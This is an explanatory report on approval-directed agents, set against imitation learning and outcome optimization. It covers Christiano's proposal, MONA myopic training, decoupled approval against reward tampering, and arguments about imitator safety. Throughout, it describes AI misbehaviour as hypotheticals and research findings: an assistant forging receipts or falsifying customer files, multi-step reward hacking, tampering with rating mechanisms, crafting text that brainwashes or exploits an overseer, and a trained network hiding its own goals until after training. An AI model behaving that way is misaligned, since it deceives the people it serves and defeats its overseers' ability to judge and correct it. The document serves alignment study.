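# Approval-directed agents between imitation and goal-directed optimization

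## Three ways for an agent to choose an action

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes whichever action it expects an overseer to rate most highly. The overseer is a person, or a person with AI help, and their rating of an action is called approval. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014 in *Approval directed agents* as an alternative to machines that pursue goals.

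An approval-directed agent falls between two more familiar designs. An imitator acts as a human demonstrator would in its place. An outcome optimizer chooses actions for the value of their results, however distant. Imitation is the more cautious design, and Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. An outcome optimizer can achieve results that no human knows how to achieve, including some that no human wants.

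### A complaint answered three ways

The following example and its numbers are invented. A shop uses an AI assistant to answer complaints. A customer writes that she paid for express delivery, but her lamp came a week late. The assistant can ignore her, only apologize, apologize and offer a discount, or send her a forged receipt for standard delivery.

A clerk used to answer these messages. He apologized in 80% of cases and ignored the other 20%, when he was busy. The shop's manager acts as overseer and rates replies from 0 to 1. The shop also records a score for each case a month later, based on what it cost and whether the customer wrote again.

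| Reply | Clerk's frequency | Manager's rating | Recorded payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the message | 20% | below 0.7 | below 5 |
| Apologize | 80% | 0.7 | 5 |
| Apologize and offer a discount | 0% | 0.9 | 6 |
| Send a forged receipt | 0% | 0.1 | 10 |

An imitator that has learned from the clerk apologizes about four times in five and ignores the customer the rest of the time, because it copies his lapses along with his good habits. It almost never offers a discount or forges anything, since he never did.

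The approval-directed agent compares the ratings and offers the discount. It also never ignores a customer, because an apology alone already rates higher. (Strictly, it compares its own predictions of the manager's ratings, so a bad prediction can still produce a bad reply.)

The outcome optimizer chooses by the last column, which doesn't reflect whether a receipt is genuine, so it forges the receipt. The customer gives up, the case costs nothing, and the record shows a 10.

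Now suppose the manager stops reading replies and rates each action by dividing its recorded payoff by ten. An apology gets 0.5, the discount 0.6 and the forgery 1.0. The approval-directed agent still takes the action with the highest rating, so it now forges the receipt, which only the manager's reading of the replies had prevented.

He could also rate each reply without waiting for the record, using only the payoff he expects from it. If he thinks the customer will believe the forged receipt, he predicts a 10 and the forgery wins. If he thinks she will find her order confirmation and complain in public, he might predict a 1 instead. He gave his original rating of 0.1 because he saw that the document was forged and disapproved of it, whatever its payoff.

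### Who predicts the consequences

All three agents' choices depend on someone or something predicting what happens after the reply is sent. For the imitator, the prediction is the clerk's: he apologized because he had seen apologies calm people down, and the imitator can learn to apologize without learning why. For the outcome optimizer, the prediction comes from the agent's own model of the world, or from a training process that tries many replies and strengthens the ones that led to good outcomes. For the approval-directed agent, it comes from the overseer, who predicts where an action will lead and uses that prediction to rate it. This report calls the overseer's prediction foresight.

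*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah on work at Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction for agents that learn from rewards. Under "foresight-via-reward", the person who sets the rewards gives higher rewards to actions that look useful for later. Under "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm itself credits an action with the rewards that come after it. They consider foresight-via-reward much easier to understand and control, because a human has already predicted that the rewarded actions would be valuable. This reason concerns who makes the prediction, and the human can still predict wrongly.

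Approval lies between imitation and goal-directed optimization because the agent can select an action that no demonstrator ever took, but only if the overseer sees merit in it. The clerk never offered a discount, so an imitator had nothing to copy. The manager may never have thought of one either, but he can recognize a sensible offer when he reads it. Farquhar and colleagues add that such an agent might work at a speed and scale beyond any human, or come up with a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. *Approval directed agents* describes the agent's performance as limited by the weaker of the two parties' abilities, since an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer.

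The restriction also makes the agent reject some good ideas. In the invented example, a fifth reply might be a two-line note telling the customer how to claim her delivery fee back from the courier. Its recorded payoff is 9 and it harms nobody, but the manager finds it curt and rates it 0.4, so the approval-directed agent passes it over. An outcome optimizer with no forgery available would send it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss for systems far more capable than people, where a plan that nobody understands could do great damage. The loss is less clearly worth accepting for a shop's complaints desk.

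Where approval falls between imitation and goal-directed optimization varies with outcome dependence, the degree to which a rating draws on what happened after the action, either in reality or in a simulation. Suppose the manager's rating is a weighted average of the recorded payoff divided by ten, with weight w, and his own judgement, with weight 1 − w. The discount then scores 0.9 − 0.3w and the forgery 0.1 + 0.9w, so the forgery scores higher once w exceeds two thirds. This threshold would be lower if the forgery were more lucrative or the manager minded it less.

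Approval raises two questions. The first is how much of imitation's safety remains when a person rates actions instead of providing them for the agent to copy. The second is how an overseer who rates actions by their expected consequences can reintroduce the pursuit of outcomes, even when the agent considers only the next rating. The answer to the second question depends on how a training algorithm assigns credit over time.

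### Rewards now and rewards later

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training an agent to make a sequence of decisions by giving it numerical rewards. The definitions below follow Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field.

At each step the agent faces a situation, called the state s, and takes an action a. Its policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The clerk's policy is π(apologize | complaint) = 0.8 and π(ignore | complaint) = 0.2. The simplest way to build an imitator is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each state.

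The reward, R(s, a), is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step t to the end of the episode (one run of the task from start to finish), with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, when γ = 0.99, and counts in full when γ = 1.

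The value function gives the return to expect from a state when the agent follows a given policy from there on: V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], where E stands for the expected value. The Q-function does the same for a state and a first action together: Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]. It gives the total to expect from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. If the policy afterwards is the best possible one, the Q-function satisfies

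Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best continuation.

A two-day version of the complaint, also invented, shows how this affects an agent's choices. On day one, the assistant writes a note in the customer's file. An accurate note earns a reward of 1, and a false note saying the customer chose standard delivery earns 0. On day two, the assistant replies to the customer. An apology earns 5 whatever the file contains. A refusal that cites the file earns 10 if the note is false and 0 if it is accurate, because an accurate note proves the customer right.

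With γ = 1, the accurate note has a Q-value of 1 + 5 = 6 and the false note has 0 + 10 = 10. For other discount factors the values are 1 + 5γ and 10γ, so the false note has the higher value whenever γ exceeds 0.2. Ordinary RL credits an action with all the rewards that follow it in the episode, so it trains the assistant to falsify the file unless the designer discounts future rewards very steeply.

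Myopic training reinforces each action only by its own immediate rating and never by later rewards. It amounts to setting γ = 0, so that the agent learns the policy

π(s) = argmax R(s, a),

that is, the action with the largest immediate reward. On day one the accurate note wins by 1 to 0, and on day two, with an accurate file, the apology wins by 5 to 0. The assistant ends up with a total of 6, having never learned the route to 10.

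By itself this makes for a short-sighted assistant. Suppose that on day one it could phone the courier instead of writing a note. The call earns nothing that day but lets it write a better apology the next, worth 8 instead of 5. Ordinary RL would prefer the call to the accurate note, by 8 to 6. Myopic training on these rewards would never teach it. The remedy is for the overseer to supply the missing foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the paper behind the blog post, write the quantity to maximize as a sum,

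R(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. If the manager sees the point of the call and adds 3 for it, and adds nothing for a note, the call wins by 3 to 1. The paper sets one condition on A: it must not depend on observing what the action actually led to.

"Myopic" here describes the training, not necessarily how the trained agent reasons. If the overseer rewards far-sighted actions, the agent may well have to think far ahead to find them. The formula also shows how the protection could disappear. If the manager chose A so that each action's total rating equalled its Q-value, he would in effect rate the false note at 10 and the accurate one at 6. The assistant would then falsify the file to get the higher immediate rating, even with γ still at zero.

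### Reward hacking in one step or in several

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly but that the designer would not want. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough to earn a high reward. The forged receipt is an example when the recorded payoff serves as the reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are necessary but not sufficient alone. The false note and the refusal meet that definition. A false note followed by an apology earns 5, and an accurate note followed by a refusal earns 1, both less than the honest total of 6. A false note followed by a refusal earns 10.

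Myopic training removes the incentive for the combination, because the 10 earned on day two does not count towards the note on day one. It does not stop the assistant from exploiting a false note that is already there. If a careless colleague had entered the wrong delivery option, the refusal would earn 10 immediately, and a myopically trained assistant would learn to send it. Myopic training also does not prevent a forgery good enough that the manager mistakes it for a real receipt and rates it 0.95, and that rating gives an approval-directed agent a strong incentive to produce one.

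Farquhar and colleagues argue that it is worth accepting a lower return to remove only the multi-step kind, because single actions are easier to judge. A single action offers fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation, whereas the early steps of a plan can corrupt the evidence people use to judge the later ones, as the false note does. A long plan can also lead to situations no human has met before, where nobody can say whether the reward still measures the right thing.

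The argument depends heavily on what counts as a step, and the designer has much control over that. In the paper, a step ends when the agent receives either a reward or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. If the shop had the assistant write the note and the reply in a single step and scored them together, falsifying the file and citing it would become one action worth 10, and myopic training would reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate each one accurately.

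## Christiano's proposal of 2014

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano describes the design using a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest version, Arthur contains a system that can answer questions in plain English. For each action, the question is how good Hugh would call it, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

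Hugh rarely has to do any of this, because Arthur only needs to predict his answer. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once and spend his time on other things.

Arthur chooses the actions Hugh would rate most highly, but Hugh's judgement can be poor. In chess, an ideal player would make a winning sacrifice even if Hugh would still think it a blunder after hours of study, but Arthur would play something else. A brilliant Hugh wouldn't help much if Arthur were too weak to predict which moves he would like. Performance is therefore limited by whichever is weaker, Hugh's judgement or Arthur's ability to predict it.

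Christiano suggests several ways to raise the limit. The imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than would make sense in practice, and he can have powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also rate smaller decisions. In chess, he could rate the program's choices about which lines of play to explore next, rather than its moves. A system that makes billions of such choices a second, each with Hugh's careful approval, could be much smarter than Hugh. Christiano also allows Hugh hindsight, which is riskier. If Hugh knows how things turned out, his ratings have high outcome dependence, and ratings of that kind made the forged receipt win in the complaints example.

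### How Hugh should rate

Christiano wants Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so the design includes foresight from the start.

In simple settings Hugh can give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. If Arthur can predict his answers exactly, it then does whatever Hugh would tell it to do, and the design comes very close to imitation. (Plain copying has a difficulty of its own, since a machine can do some tasks only in very inhuman ways.)

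All-or-nothing ratings become dangerous once Arthur is uncertain. Christiano's example is a bridge that may collapse. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the alternative is a detour. Hugh gives crossing a 1 and the detour a 0 if the bridge is sound, and the reverse if it isn't. Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives onto the bridge.

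These ratings record which action was best but not by how much. Hugh could fix this by giving a very bad rating to a crossing that ends in collapse and taking off only a little for excessive caution. Christiano gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. In them, the detour earns 0.999 whatever the state of the bridge.

| Hugh's ratings | Safe crossing | Collapse | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of detour |
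|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Graded | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

With graded ratings, Arthur takes the detour. It crosses the bridge whenever 1 − p exceeds d, where p is the chance of collapse and d is the detour's rating, so it would still cross if Hugh rated the detour 0.98. Hugh's ratings must therefore express how much better or worse each possible result is. Arthur weighs results by their probability, much as an outcome optimizer does, but it uses Hugh's values and Hugh's view of the future.

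The other remedy is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knew when it acted. He rates crossing highly only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe, so if Arthur has a 1% doubt, crossing gets a low rating even if the bridge would have held. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies, and says this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

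### When Hugh or Arthur makes a mistake

Much of the case for approval depends on what happens when somebody builds the system slightly wrong. If Hugh is apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially, Christiano expects Arthur to do half-hearted work, which Hugh would soon notice. An outcome optimizer with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people who found it would change the goal, but Arthur has a reason to hide errors only if Hugh approves of the hiding. On this view, if Arthur were cleverer than Hugh expected, it would merely waste some of its cleverness.

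Christiano also wants to avoid locking in early decisions. Someone who builds a goal-directed agent may have to settle in advance how it should treat tiny probabilities, infinite stakes or disputed questions in decision theory, and the agent may never correct a bad answer. In a later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, he argues that an approval-directed agent needs only provisional answers. If a repugnant action followed from its current theory, Hugh would disapprove and the agent wouldn't take it. The agent can also change its reasoning, or even its overseer, when Hugh approves.

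The same post explains why rating actions may be easier for Hugh than rating outcomes. He might have to become radically wiser before he could judge a whole future lasting billions of years, but to judge an action he needs to know only what the AI knows. Suppose Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh has to work out which box is more likely to hold it given Arthur's evidence and thinking time, not where the diamond actually is. This is much easier, though still hard if Arthur has read a million documents and Hugh has read twelve.

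Willingness to accept correction follows from the same rule. Many researchers had argued that almost any rational agent would protect its goals from modification, since a modified agent would no longer pursue them. Christiano replies in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an agent guided by the short-term preferences of its overseer, Hugh, turns off when Hugh presses the button because Hugh prefers it to turn off. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares Hugh's long-term values could become his adversary if their values differed slightly. An approval-directed agent that is slightly wrong about what Hugh wants can still predict that he would like it to improve its understanding, so Christiano expects small errors to shrink over time.

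By then Christiano had grouped approval-directed agents with imitators, and with agents that infer what the user would like them to do at the moment, under the name "act-based agents". He argued that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that a user wouldn't approve of being killed, wouldn't kill himself and doesn't want to be killed. He also wrote that all these agents have only as much foresight as their users, which he considered a drawback but also part of the reason they are robust.

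Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, objected to this optimism. According to Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a system that predicts human approval might arrive at a general rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility. If its notion of utility differed slightly from theirs, the system could predict that its users would approve of being killed. Christiano was not persuaded. This prediction looks comically bad to a person, so he sees the dispute as being about how hard it would be for a machine to recognize that the prediction is bad, or at least doubtful.

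Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that recognizing whether a plan misleads someone is easier than inventing the deception. This is a fair answer when Arthur, the agent, chooses an action because it is manipulative. It is less convincing when Arthur makes an innocent error in a situation unlike anything in the training data. Christiano largely sets that case aside and suggests adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which the system fails and training on them.

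### Learning approval from examples

If Arthur did not already understand English, it would have to learn what "Hugh's approval" means from examples. In this version, Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and of approval_T(a), the rating of action a at time T. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected approval_T(a). Hugh can later enter a rating for any action and any time, including actions Arthur never took.

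Christiano compares this with AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and acts to maximize its total future reward. AIXI would seize control of its reward if it could. A clever enough Arthur also learns that approval_T(a) is whatever someone will later type in, but Christiano says it will not try to manipulate those judgements.

One reader thought this too strong, and asked what would stop Arthur from showing Hugh an argument that would brainwash him into giving it maximum approval. Christiano answered with four quantities: the ratings that Hugh and a hacked Hugh would each give to hacking and to doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hugh rates doing nothing 0.9 and hacking 0.1, while a hacked Hugh rates them 0 and 1. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead compares the 0.9 it gets for doing nothing with the 1 it gets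 after a hack, and hacks. Arthur uses a single estimate h of the probability that the hack occurs and applies it to both actions:

- doing nothing: 0.9(1 − h)
- hacking: 0.1(1 − h) + h

Hacking has the higher expected rating only when h exceeds about 0.44. If Arthur thinks it is unlikely to hack, it therefore doesn't, but if it expects to hack, it has a reason to do so, and the belief is self-fulfilling. Christiano conceded this, and put more trust in giving Arthur a small set of actions and in having Hugh rate an action as he would if it had never happened.

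Rating untaken actions does protect against a milder case. In another of Christiano's examples, action X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but he always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. An agent rated only on the action it has just taken gets a rating 0.1 higher for X than for Y. Arthur compares the two under the same conditions and picks Y.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned this idea into a training method at DeepMind. Write δ(s, k) for the overseer's true rating of action k in state s, and c for whatever the agent's behaviour has added to the recorded rating. In the usual arrangement the agent gets a rating for the action a it took, so even with γ = 0 it learns to maximize

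δ(s, a) + E[c | s, a],

and an action that inflates c gets the credit. Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. The inflation then has nothing to do with the action under review, and on average it cancels out of the update, which leaves the agent to maximize δ(s, k).

They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. In the main task, the results for ordinary RL and for agents trained with policy gradients (a method that directly raises the probability of well-rated actions) were as follows.

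| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary RL with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary RL on rewards out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Myopic training prevented most of the tampering. The agent trained on approval of its own actions threw the blocks about if it came across them while gathering apples, but it didn't go looking for them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. Imitators that learned from demonstrations stored out of reach tampered in 8% of episodes, so on this task decoupled approval did about as well as imitation.

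The overseer in these experiments was a Q-function learned from the true rewards, with far better foresight than most people in Hugh's role would have. The proof also assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, like Christiano's 0.2. That assumption fails if Hugh is brainwashed into reversing his preferences, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes many realistic kinds of corruption.

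### Approval for steps of reasoning

Arthur has to predict Hugh's ratings, and it might do so by pursuing a goal internally. If it runs a calculation because doing so helps it reach the goal of predicting Hugh well, the designer has only moved the outcome optimizer inside Arthur. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes applying approval to the internal decisions too, so that Arthur runs the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly.

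Christiano thinks an internally approval-directed agent could work better than one that only maximizes Hugh's approval of the final action. Suppose Hugh would mistakenly give a high rating to some action he doesn't understand. An agent that only maximizes ratings may find that action and take it. An internally approval-directed agent would first have to take a step such as "look for proposals that Hugh will misread", which Hugh wouldn't approve of.

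The regress has to stop somewhere, because working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number in memory requires moving more numbers. Christiano ends it with ordinary program instructions and simple heuristics, as in a goal-directed agent. A sceptic can still object that Hugh may misjudge a reasoning step as easily as an action, so the same errors would just occur at a lower level. Christiano hopes they do less damage there, since the lowest-level routines would be weaker than Hugh and less able to fool him.

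*Abstract approval-direction* sets out the choice more formally. Let V(a) be the extent to which Hugh would consider action a good on reflection. A designer can select every internal decision for its effect on V(a), or can give each internal decision i its own function Vᵢ, which rates the options at that point. Christiano prefers the separate functions where a designer can build them. He doesn't think that optimizing everything for V(a) would necessarily be disastrous, because a bad action would still score badly in the end. This defence depends on V being accurate. If V comes from a fallible person's ratings, a search for actions with high V can find ones that the person rates highly by mistake.

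The proposal also relies on Hugh improving along with Arthur. Christiano would start with a simple agent and a simple overseer, and let the agent advise Hugh, help him judge in real time, or oversee a more powerful successor. Each overseer only has to recognize the next improvement. Christiano later developed this idea into a training scheme called amplification.

In 2014 Christiano doubted that every way of building AI could produce an approval-directed agent. He saw several obstacles for black-box search, which tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, without insight into how they work. Data on approval would be scarce, and the designer would have no control over the agent's internal workings. An agent that maximized approval in tests might also pursue something else afterwards, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximize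 it.

He later withdrew that conclusion in a note on the post. He had come to think that black-box search, or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters that produces modern AI systems), could probably yield approval-directed agents, and he made it his priority to show how, or to find out what prevented it. The change made the proposal much more relevant to the systems people build. It also made internal approval harder to rely on, because gradient descent on final ratings doesn't by itself give Hugh a say in the reasoning that led to those ratings.

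### The word "most"

Arthur takes the action Hugh would *most* approve of, and Christiano admits in *In defense of maximization* that the word "most" is unsettling. He imagines a system that takes most of its actions unsupervised, while an overseer reviews a small random fraction before they happen. The system chooses each action to get the best possible rating if it is reviewed. But approval is only a proxy for good consequences, and the two are especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The top-rated proposal might be one Hugh misunderstands, or an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely displaying the proposal could compromise his computer and take over the rating.

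Christiano gives four reasons for being less worried than this suggests. One is that Hugh rates actions instead of outcomes. A search over all possible futures could find countless horrible ways to satisfy a goal as literally stated, whereas a search over actions would have to find one that gets a high rating by misleading or attacking Hugh. Christiano considers this a narrower and more tractable problem.

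Hugh also needn't judge alone. Other AI systems of similar ability can point out misunderstandings and raise the strongest objections, and Hugh could moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals. Slightly weaker systems can also help him look for flaws in the rating process before he sees a proposal, which matters if the proposal is an attack that does irreversible harm as soon as he looks at it. The protection depends on honest helpers and on Hugh's ability to tell who has won the argument. In a more concrete version of the design, Christiano dropped a similar safeguard, in which a weaker AI filtered proposals before the overseer read them, because the stronger systems might find ways to communicate with the weaker one.

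His remaining reason was internal approval, under which Hugh would try to reject any reasoning that searches for ways to exploit him. Christiano concluded that the worry about maximization wasn't a deal-breaker, though he said he would be more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, took the point further in a comment on act-based agents. He granted that actions close to good human behaviour might also be good, so long as the agent samples from the range of things humans do. But an agent that optimizes can go outside that range and may find a catastrophic action that its model of approval happens to score very highly. Moving from imitation to approval therefore loses a real protection, since an agent imitating the clerk would almost never forge a receipt, however highly a forgery might score.

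Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a broader case in 2022 against agents that aim to get high marks from an evaluator. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. A child who cares about her evaluation has a reason to look for ways to fool her. Turner was about 95% confident that people won't train an evaluator secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter than the agent.

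Turner recognizes that approval-directed agents search over single actions, which are exponentially fewer than plans. He expects little trouble when the agent has few actions to choose from, but if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find text that exploits the overseer. His argument applies to agents that are trying to get high ratings, and he distinguishes this from using ratings in training. A network that earned good ratings throughout its training may have learned to pursue something else, for better or worse.

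Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind MONA, replied that Turner's alternative carries a similar risk. The mother might try to instil a love of hard work and instead get a child who loves difficulty, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. That child would be optimizing for the wrong thing without trying to fool anyone. Shah added that an evaluator can be imperfect as long as it is robust enough that the agent can't exploit its errors. The two disagreed about whether the evaluator or the instilled value is easier to get right, and neither had evidence that could settle it.

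Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, tries to save Christiano's idea without amplification, which he doesn't believe would work. Following a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, he stresses *when* the evaluation takes place. If an agent cares about the rating it will eventually receive, it has a reason to brainwash Hugh, because the brainwashed Hugh will approve. If the agent instead evaluates the plan by consulting Hugh as he is now, the plan scores very badly and the agent drops it.

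Byrnes thinks people already work this way when they act out of pride. Suppose Alex admires someone who prizes honesty. He would love that person's approval, but he wouldn't want to lie to get it, because when he considers lying, he imagines that person being appalled. The example suggests that such a motive can exist in a capable mind, but Byrnes says he doesn't know how to create that motive.

The proposal faces two difficulties. An AI would have to evaluate far more plans than the real Hugh could inspect, so it needs a learned model of him, which may stop predicting his judgments accurately. The model would also share Hugh's ignorance. If the AI is inventing a new technology and considers an experiment described in terms Hugh has never heard of, even an accurate model of him couldn't usefully evaluate it.

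## The block-stacking robot and the limits of imitation

An imitator doesn't need a model of Hugh's opinions, since it only copies what he would do. In *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, Christiano writes that the main advantage of such a "copycat" is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless its user would, and this protection works even if nobody foresees the scheme or recognizes it as harmful.

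The protection depends on how good the copy is. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator with a provable version of this protection. The imitator keeps a collection of possible models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well they fit his past actions. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model gives that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act himself.

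Suppose the imitator has two credible models of the clerk in the complaints example. One predicts that he apologizes 80% of the time and ignores the customer 20% of the time, and the other predicts that he apologizes 70% of the time and ignores her 30% of the time. The imitator then apologizes with probability 70%, ignores her with probability 20% and calls the clerk over with probability 10%. It never forges a receipt by itself if at least one credible model gives forgery a probability of zero.

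Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks for help less often over time, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. They tested the method in a simulated travel agency whose clients leave if the restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

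The proof is much less reassuring than the simulation. With the travel agency's settings, the upper limit on an event's probability is below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The proof also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many situations.

Small copying errors can also compound exponentially. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes a learner that must keep a physical system steady without knowing which of two systems it is controlling. Any strategy that copies the expert closely destabilizes one of the two, which makes the errors grow.

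### The case that imitators won't cause extinction

Cohen and Hutter make a less formal argument that covers only the worst outcomes. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human on both counts, and easy to tell from a real one. Training makes an imitator harder to tell from people, so better training should move it further from that outcome.

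In a 2024 forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, and that there is no data on what people would do if they could. He thinks imitators are probably safe because they won't have godlike powers. Geoffrey Miller asked whom the system would imitate, since some extremists do want most people dead. Neither comment does much to weaken the claim that a typical person wouldn't choose extinction. Both also apply to approval-directed agents, since a bad overseer can rate a takeover highly just as a bad demonstrator can attempt one.

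Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planners that developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict only the planners. An approval-directed agent fits neither description, because it seeks a high rating but considers only the next one.

Whether their case extends to approval depends on their replies to six objections. Five of the objections have obvious counterparts for ratings. The exception is the objection that a system that imitates text might continue a story about a superintelligence in character.

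In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger raised the concern that a flexible system that learns to imitate human decisions will probably learn something like the planning behind them, but not exactly. A person plans over a limited time and wants only so much of anything, and the system might learn to plan without those limits. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this mattered. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system has to fit all its data, and even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure the paper is good.

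Ratings support this reply less well than demonstrations do. Each time the clerk apologizes, the imitator learns that he did none of the other things he could have done, including things nobody has thought of. A rating of 0.7 for an apology gives no direct information about forging receipts. If the manager had only ever rated honest replies, the rule "he likes whatever ends the complaint cheaply" might fit all his ratings, and it would predict a high rating for forgery. Yudkowsky raises the same kind of worry about a system that believes people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility.

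Yudkowsky also supplied two of the six objections. One is that predicting well requires deciding what to think about, so some part of the system must make those decisions with the aim of accuracy, and it could best achieve that aim by seizing the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to believe it can affect the world. Its choices have only changed the course of a computation that ends when the prediction comes out, and the simplest model that fits this experience includes no influence on anything outside. The answer works equally well for an agent that learns from a fixed file of old ratings. It is weaker for an agent that learns from ratings of its own actions, because each choice then has an effect outside the computation, where Hugh sees it and returns a rating.

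His other objection is that a system able to simulate a person planning must itself contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine takes a goal and a list of possible actions and produces only a plan. If it works out which emails a person would send to get some computers manufactured, it doesn't thereby send them. An approval-directed agent, however, does carry out what its planner finds, so it can rely only on that planner looking for one well-rated action at a time.

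Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained network might contain a part with its own goals, which behaves well during training so that training doesn't change it, and pursues those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that in an imitator, the only useful thing such a part could do during training is pass on the output of another part that predicts the human. That takes no intelligence, they argue, so further training should replace the part with something simpler. They concede that this depends on how the network is built. They also note that the original examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. An agent that learns from ratings by reinforcement learning can't rely on that defence.

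The last of the five is Christiano's, and he considers it only possibly correct. A good predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and will insert well-timed errors to serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter find this needlessly complicated, because the beings would have to pick our world out of many, and a hypothesis that specifies our world directly is simpler. Their reply applies equally well to predicted ratings and predicted actions.

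### Three seconds, ten seconds or failure

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced system will imitate people well, but Christiano's block-stacking robot can't. The human who trains it stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds on 95% of his attempts. On the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the same way as the human.

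Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want the robot to spend the 10 seconds it needs to stack them. Christiano points out that many natural definitions of the best copy instead favour a robot that fails every time.

One such definition uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the robot's behaviour compared with the human's, it is

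KL(robot‖human) = Σ robot(x) ln[robot(x) / human(x)],

where the sum runs over everything x that the robot might do. If the robot always fails, the sum has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.05). This is ln 20, or about 3 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the robot always stacks slowly, the human's probability for what it does is zero, and the divergence is infinite.

The result holds even if the human takes 10 seconds once in a million attempts. Slow stacking then has a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, still far more than the divergence of 3 for failing. The closest copy keeps the human's relative frequencies for the outcomes the robot can produce, so it would fail 50,000 times for each slow success. Swapping the two distributions doesn't help either, because the robot never stacks in 3 seconds, which makes KL(human‖robot) infinite for both strategies.

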